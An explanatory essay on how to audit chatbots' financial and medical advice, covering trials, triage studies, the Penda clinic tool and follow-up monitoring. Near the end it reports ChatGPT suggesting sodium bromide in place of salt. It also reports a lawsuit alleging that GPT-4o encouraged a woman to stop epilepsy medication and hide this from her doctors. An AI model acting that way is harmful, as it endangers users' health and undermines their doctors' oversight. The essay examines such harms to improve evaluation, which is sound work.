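Tests of chatbots' financial advice have found worrying mistakes, but published accounts can lack the detail needed to calculate an error rate. TechRadar's article, an opinion piece by the founder of a financial company, describes three tests. In the first, researchers gave major chatbots five financial scenarios, compared the answers with those of certified planners, and found that the chatbots missed emotional and situational context. In the second, Sky News asked three chatbots what to do with £16,000 of savings and got incomplete answers that leaned towards US products and rules. The third, an investigation, found that Claude had described the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as registered with the FCA, although the FCA had ordered it to stop regulated activity in the UK in 2021.

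The article gives no error rate for any of these tests, and five scenarios are too few to estimate one usefully. A chatbot that handled all five perfectly might still fail on as many as 45% of similar questions. PRBench is far larger and has expert rubrics, but most of its questions come from professionals, so a good score wouldn't show that a chatbot can advise Daniel.

A proper test is affordable. Two advisers who knew each saver's full circumstances could each review the same 1,000 AI conversations with ordinary savers. At half an hour per conversation for each adviser, the work would take 1,000 hours in total and cost $60,000 to $180,000 at Mercor's rates. If they found 10% of the advice unsuitable, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

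Live services are harder for outsiders to assess. Utah has published how often doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI, so critics can dispute the figures. FINRA's rule requires brokers to write inspection reports and keep them for at least three years, but does not require them to publish the reports. A broker could therefore audit its AI advice carefully without the public learning how often that advice is wrong.

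### Late losses and luck

The results of financial advice come late and depend heavily on luck, so auditors can't just wait to see which clients lose money. By the time a 35-year-old client discovers a mistake, the model that advised him will be long out of use.

To see how much luck matters, suppose suitable portfolios earn *d* percentage points a year more than unsuitable ones on average, but the gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of *s* points. The number of years an auditor needs before the average gap stands out from chance, at the usual 95% level, is roughly:

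*Years = (1.96 × s ÷ d)²*

If the annual results of two advisers differ by one point on average, and the standard deviation of that gap is five points, an auditor needs about 96 years of results to distinguish the gap from chance at 95% confidence. If the average gap is three points, the auditor still needs about 11 years. An auditor who judged advice by two years of results could easily rate the worse adviser higher.

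In medicine, an auditor can often solve this problem by counting more patients, because one person's kidney injury doesn't make a stranger's more likely in the same week. Savers' results move together because they depend on the same markets. If any two clients' results have a correlation of *r*, then *n* clients provide only as much evidence about the average result as this number of unrelated ones:

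*Effective number of clients = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

If clients' investment outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 clients provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and so do 100,000. Expert judgements of suitability avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the market later performed, so a larger sample of them provides more information.

### When many clients lose together

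When one chatbot advises many clients, a single fault can also give all of them bad advice at once. If 100,000 clients have human advisers who make mistakes independently, and each client has a 1% chance of bad advice, about 1,000 clients will get it, almost always between 900 and 1,100. If a single chatbot advises them all and has a 1% chance of a fault that affects everyone, the average is still 1,000, but there is a 99% chance that the fault affects nobody and a 1% chance that it affects all 100,000. Human advisers aren't fully independent, since a firm can push them all to sell the same poor product, but using one model makes it more likely that every client gets bad advice.

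An audit can find a common fault of this kind fairly easily. If the chatbot misadvises everyone within a year of retirement, and they make up 5% of its users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A fault that appears suddenly is more dangerous. ASIC gives the example of an algorithm that nobody updated after a change in the law. Every answer that relies on the old rule becomes wrong on the same day, and a monthly audit might not reveal the fault for weeks. ASIC therefore expects firms to review their algorithms whenever the law or the market changes.

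Insurance may not cover all the losses from a flawed algorithm. Money Management notes that an insurer may treat them as a single claim. If 400 clients each lose £10,000, the total is £4 million. A policy that pays up to £1 million per claim, with no overall limit, could cover the full amount if each loss were a separate claim, but only £1 million if they counted as one. IOSCO also sees a risk that one failure could spread across many firms if they all depend on the same AI provider.

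When automated advice turns out to be faulty, a firm that has kept its conversations and model versions can search for every client who received it. This is much harder when hundreds of human advisers have given the same advice in private meetings. The firm can then contact those clients, including people like Daniel who haven't yet noticed a loss. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may have no equivalent duty to look for them.

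## Does advice that experts approve lead to good outcomes for users?

A pharmacist who approves an answer about ibuprofen is judging the text, and a customer who reads it can still come to harm. Suppose the answer tells customers to avoid ibuprofen if they take a water tablet (a diuretic). One customer takes a pill that combines a diuretic with an ACE inhibitor, doesn't realise the warning applies to her, and buys ibuprofen. Another understands the warning but takes ibuprofen anyway because his knees hurt.

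An expert's approval of an answer doesn't show that the user understood and followed it, or that the user ended up better off. Most of the evidence on expert supervision measures only expert approval. Doctors rated the treatment plans from Google's AMIE, but patients never saw them. Utah's agreement rates measure how often doctors approved and don't track whether patients recovered.

### People using chatbots did worse than the chatbots alone

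The largest test of the second claim is a University of Oxford randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults, described in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026). Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios; in one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what they would do, for instance see a GP or go to hospital. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

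Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that models given the full scenarios identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action about 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. People who used a search engine instead identified the condition more than 40% of the time.

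The models lost most of their advantage in the conversation. Participants often didn't know which facts to give, and tended to reveal them a few at a time. The models' replies mixed good and bad suggestions that people struggled to tell apart, and some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o, both mentioning a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the one who had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" to get help immediately, but advised the other, who had a "terrible headache", to rest in a dark room.

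A doctor who tested GPT-4o with the full scenario would probably have approved its answer, but the second participant never received that answer. Expert ratings of replies to complete, well-written questions can therefore make an assistant look much safer than it is in use. But even with all the facts, the models chose the right action only 56% of the time, so some participants made mistakes because the advice was wrong.

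The participants were also imagining their symptoms, whereas real patients know more about how they feel and have more reason to pay attention, though they may be frightened or confused. The models were from 2024, and a newer assistant that asks better questions might close much of the gap. A higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show that it had, because the older models already had most of the knowledge they needed.

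A developer can check the second claim without much expert time. The Oxford doctors decided the right answers for only ten scenarios, and those answers were used for all 1,298 participants. With real users, the developer could ask a random sample to write down what they now plan to do, and pay a doctor to judge each plan along with the transcript. At six minutes per review, 300 reviews would cost about $4,500.

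### Tests of how urgently assistants send people to hospital

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that it had developed alongside HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics cover emergencies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) then tested ChatGPT Health independently. The researchers wrote 60 cases and gave the assistant 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. The assistant had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

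In half the cases, three physicians had agreed on a single correct level of urgency. For these cases, the assistant chose that level in 93% of its answers about patients who needed a doctor within weeks, but in only 48% of its answers about emergencies. In the other 52% of emergency answers, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which is under-triage (recommending less urgent care than the patient needs).

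That 52% is 33 errors in 64 answers, all about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In one answer, the assistant noted an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but reasoned that it didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. The assistant made no such errors in another 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis. Including those answers lowers the rate to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of cases.

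The banner that directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line also failed to appear consistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. A reviewer who read only the versions without results would have approved the safeguard.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the test's design produced part of the 52%. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required the assistant to answer by choosing a letter and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team gave six other models the same 60 cases, without the variations. The models under-triaged 17% of the emergencies with the original instructions, and 50% when they received the same facts in a patient's words and could answer freely.

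Every free-text error was a recommendation to be seen the same day, which the graders had to score as "within 24 to 48 hours" because that was the closest option on the scale. Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign appeared. The threefold rise therefore doesn't mean that free answers were three times as dangerous. In an earlier experiment with the team's own asthma case, models did better with free text. Three models chose the letter for emergency care in 0% to 24% of attempts, but recommended emergency care every time when they could write freely.

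These results show that the 52% figure is a poor summary, but they offer little reassurance. A doctor may approve an answer that says "be seen today, or go to hospital now if you can't finish a sentence", but the patient still has to check whether they can finish a sentence and then act accordingly. The Oxford participants had trouble with this kind of task, and neither triage study included any users.

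Newer models have also made errors on urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three assistants on questions about breathing problems, 50 of them high-risk. The table shows its results alongside the others.

| Cases | Assistant | Answers not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and ketoacidosis, lettered answers | ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 (52%) |
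| Textbook emergencies, lettered answers | ChatGPT Health | 0 of 128 |
| Asthma and ketoacidosis, lettered answers | Six other models | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| High-risk breathing questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| High-risk breathing questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| High-risk breathing questions | Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) |

The questions differ, so the table can't show whether assistants are improving. ChatGPT-5.5 was tested on only 50 questions, so its true rate on cases like these could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

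*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 answers that under-triaged an emergency, and the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23. A system that escalated only low-confidence cases to an expert would have escalated none of them.

### Better-rated care and similar outcomes in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested all three claims, although its AI advises clinicians instead of patients. The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. It displays green if it finds no problem, yellow for an optional suggestion, and red for a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

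*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda. Penda randomly gave an AI decision support tool to about half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 14 visits.

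OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits, but the blinding reduces the risk of bias in the ratings. GPT-4.1's grades of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, so a developer that relied on them alone would have reported a considerably larger benefit than the physicians found.

Clinicians didn't automatically follow good advice. In the first month, those with the tool left almost as many serious concerns unresolved as those without it. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and told each one how they compared with colleagues. After that, they acted on the alerts more often.

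Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda called them about eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance.

In a later trial designed mainly to measure patients' health, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and analysed data from 9,347 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group.

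The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw a clinician without it. After allowing for such differences, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more. The trial therefore did not establish that the tool made patients better off.

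Meanwhile, reviewers of the records again preferred the AI group's. The odds that they would judge a treatment plan appropriate were about 70% higher with the tool. Someone who looked only at expert ratings would have concluded that the tool was a clear success.

Both findings can be true, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. Korom and colleagues' figures suggest that the tool avoids about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If it also prevents five treatment failures in those 1,000 visits, only about one avoided error in 14 changes what happens to the patient within two weeks. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies, and the true number of prevented failures may be zero. Some of the other errors, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, may matter later, but 14 days is too short to find out.

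Patients also missed some of the benefit of the tool's advice because clinicians often didn't follow it fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts in the trial and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the experts thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 28% of cases. If trained clinicians make such limited use of expert-approved advice, developers can't assume that the public will do better.

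NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a research centre's announcement, calls the tool safe. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by the tool, but they warn that the trial was too small to measure rare harms, and that a study of modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients. The experts judged 4.2% of the red alerts at least somewhat unsafe, whereas an audit of an earlier version had found no unsafe output in 100 random cases. The two results are compatible, since the tool had changed and the red alerts were not a random sample, but a developer could easily have inferred too much from the audit.

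### What is known about savers

There is very little evidence for finance. PRBench, REGLLM and the comparisons of chatbots with certified planners all test what an AI writes or does. None of them tracked whether savers acted on the answers or ended up with more suitable pensions. The Oxford and Penda results can't replace this missing evidence, because choosing an investment is a different task from deciding whether to go to hospital.

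On the second claim, FCA and ASIC research on human advisers suggests that clients do little to check the advice they get and can think well of advice that experts grade poor. If savers treat a fluent chatbot the same way, they may follow its bad advice as readily as its good advice. But a sound answer might not change the mind of a saver who mistrusts pensions.

A trial like Oxford's would be feasible. Researchers could describe ten fictional savers like Daniel, have qualified advisers agree in advance which choices would suit each one, and randomly assign participants to use a chatbot, a search engine or nothing. With about 400 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points in the share who chose suitably. It would be about as large as the Oxford study and take only a few days of the advisers' time. It wouldn't show what people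 do with their own money, so the researchers would need a second study of real savers.

### Why the harm may never reach an auditor

Kaicheng Yang and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper in *Nature Health* that harmful chatbot advice often leaves no evidence that investigators can see. Digital Trends reports their main example, a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. He followed its advice to replace table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning, hallucinating and paranoid. His doctors couldn't see the conversation, which made it very hard to work out what had gone wrong.

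When a doctor gives bad advice, the patient's notes may record it, and doctors can report a drug's side effects to a monitoring system. A chatbot company has the conversation but doesn't know that the user went to hospital, and the hospital doesn't have the conversation. An expert auditing transcripts might recognise the bromide answer as dangerous, but couldn't tell whether anybody had followed it. If the answer looked reasonable, the auditor would have no reason to check it again.

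A lawsuit filed on 27 October 2026 illustrates how much an auditor might need to read. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o encouraged her to come off her medication without medical supervision and to hide this from her doctors. She died in February. OpenAI said the case involved an older version and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that no court has ruled on the allegations.

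Mint also reports that the New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and the chatbot. Her last exchange, according to the complaint, was about a headache. An auditor who saw only that exchange might not have known that she was reducing her dose of an epilepsy drug, and would have had little reason to question a reassuring reply. Auditors of long-running conversations therefore need to read the relevant history as well as the sampled answer, which makes each judgement slower and more expensive.

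### Compared with what?

Defenders of AI advice can reasonably object that these tests compare it with perfect care. Many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise search the web, wait weeks for an appointment or do nothing. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) reports that patients now ask chatbots what they once asked Google. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), even the researchers who found the failures in ChatGPT Health don't say that people should give up such tools, but they advise anyone with worsening or worrying symptoms, such as chest pain, to seek care directly.

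The objection is right that we can't tell from an error rate alone whether an assistant does more good than harm. In an invented example, 50 people need emergency care, and 30 of them would go to hospital without any advice. A chatbot persuades 12 of the other 20 to go, but wrongly reassures the remaining eight and four of the 30. An expert would find 12 dangerous answers out of 50, which is a terrible result, yet 38 people now go to hospital instead of 30. The four who would otherwise have gone are worse off because of the chatbot, and the developer is still responsible for that harm.

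The Oxford trial tested whether real chatbots produce such a gain by comparing them with web search. Participants using a chatbot made no better decisions than the control group, and were worse at identifying the condition. This is evidence against the defenders' case, at least for the models of 2024. The trial doesn't show whether chatbots benefit people who would otherwise have had no help at all, because the control group was free to look things up.

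The comparison with a long wait matters most where doctors are scarce. Agweyu and colleagues put the number of physicians in sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries. But every patient in the Penda studies saw a clinician, so those studies can't show how a chatbot would affect someone who can't see one.

In finance, no advice is sometimes safer than advice. If a 35-year-old does nothing, his pension stays in shares, which suits him. A chatbot that persuades him to move it into cash could make him miss decades of growth. But doing nothing is risky for a 62-year-old who is about to pay off his mortgage, and even a rough warning could help. An average over all savers would hide both effects, so a trial should report them separately.

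### What monitoring outcomes would add

The simplest addition is for a developer to contact a random sample of users a week after they receive advice and ask what they did and how they are. This needs no doctor or adviser until someone reports a problem. If 40 of 1,000 people said they were no better, experts could review those 40 conversations for $600, at $15 each.

Getting people to answer follow-up calls is difficult, and only about 39% of the patients in Penda's first study did. People in hospital are especially likely to miss a call, so outcomes may be worse among those who don't respond. If 4% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents are no better, the true rate is 7.7%, almost twice the rate among respondents. The later trial, which enrolled patients in advance and had research staff, lost contact with fewer than 1% of them, so good follow-up is possible for a developer willing to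 pay for it.

Incident reporting would help detect harms too rare to show up in a survey. A doctor treating an unexplained poisoning could ask whether the patient had used a chatbot and, with permission, send the conversation to an independent body. Yang and colleagues want companies to give users access to their chat histories and to build systems that flag harmful advice. They also want lawmakers to consider extending doctors' malpractice liability to chatbot companies. Reports can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported, but a few similar reports could reveal a fault that a random sample missed.

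With users' consent, an independent body could measure harm directly by matching conversations about painkillers to hospital records and counting kidney injuries in the following month. To separate the effect of the advice from users' existing health, the developer could give a new version of the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers. If one version led to kidney injury in 1 user in 1,000 and the other in 2 in 1,000, the study would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more people than most clinical trials enroll, but a small share of the users of an assistant with millions, and experts would not have to read all the conversations.

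Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than the number of participants. Flashman recalls Care.data, an English scheme to link patients' health records. Up to 1.5 million people had registered to opt out by May 2016, and NHS England closed the scheme that July. Volunteers may also differ from other users. For example, someone hiding a decision from their doctor is unlikely to agree to share the conversation.

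For savers, the equivalent would be records from pension providers and banks. Long-term returns would take decades to judge, but some consequences appear within months, such as an unexpected tax bill, an exit fee or a missed debt payment. A pension provider could also record whether customers who consulted a chatbot then moved their money, and offer a random sample of those customers a free session with an adviser while they could still change their decision.
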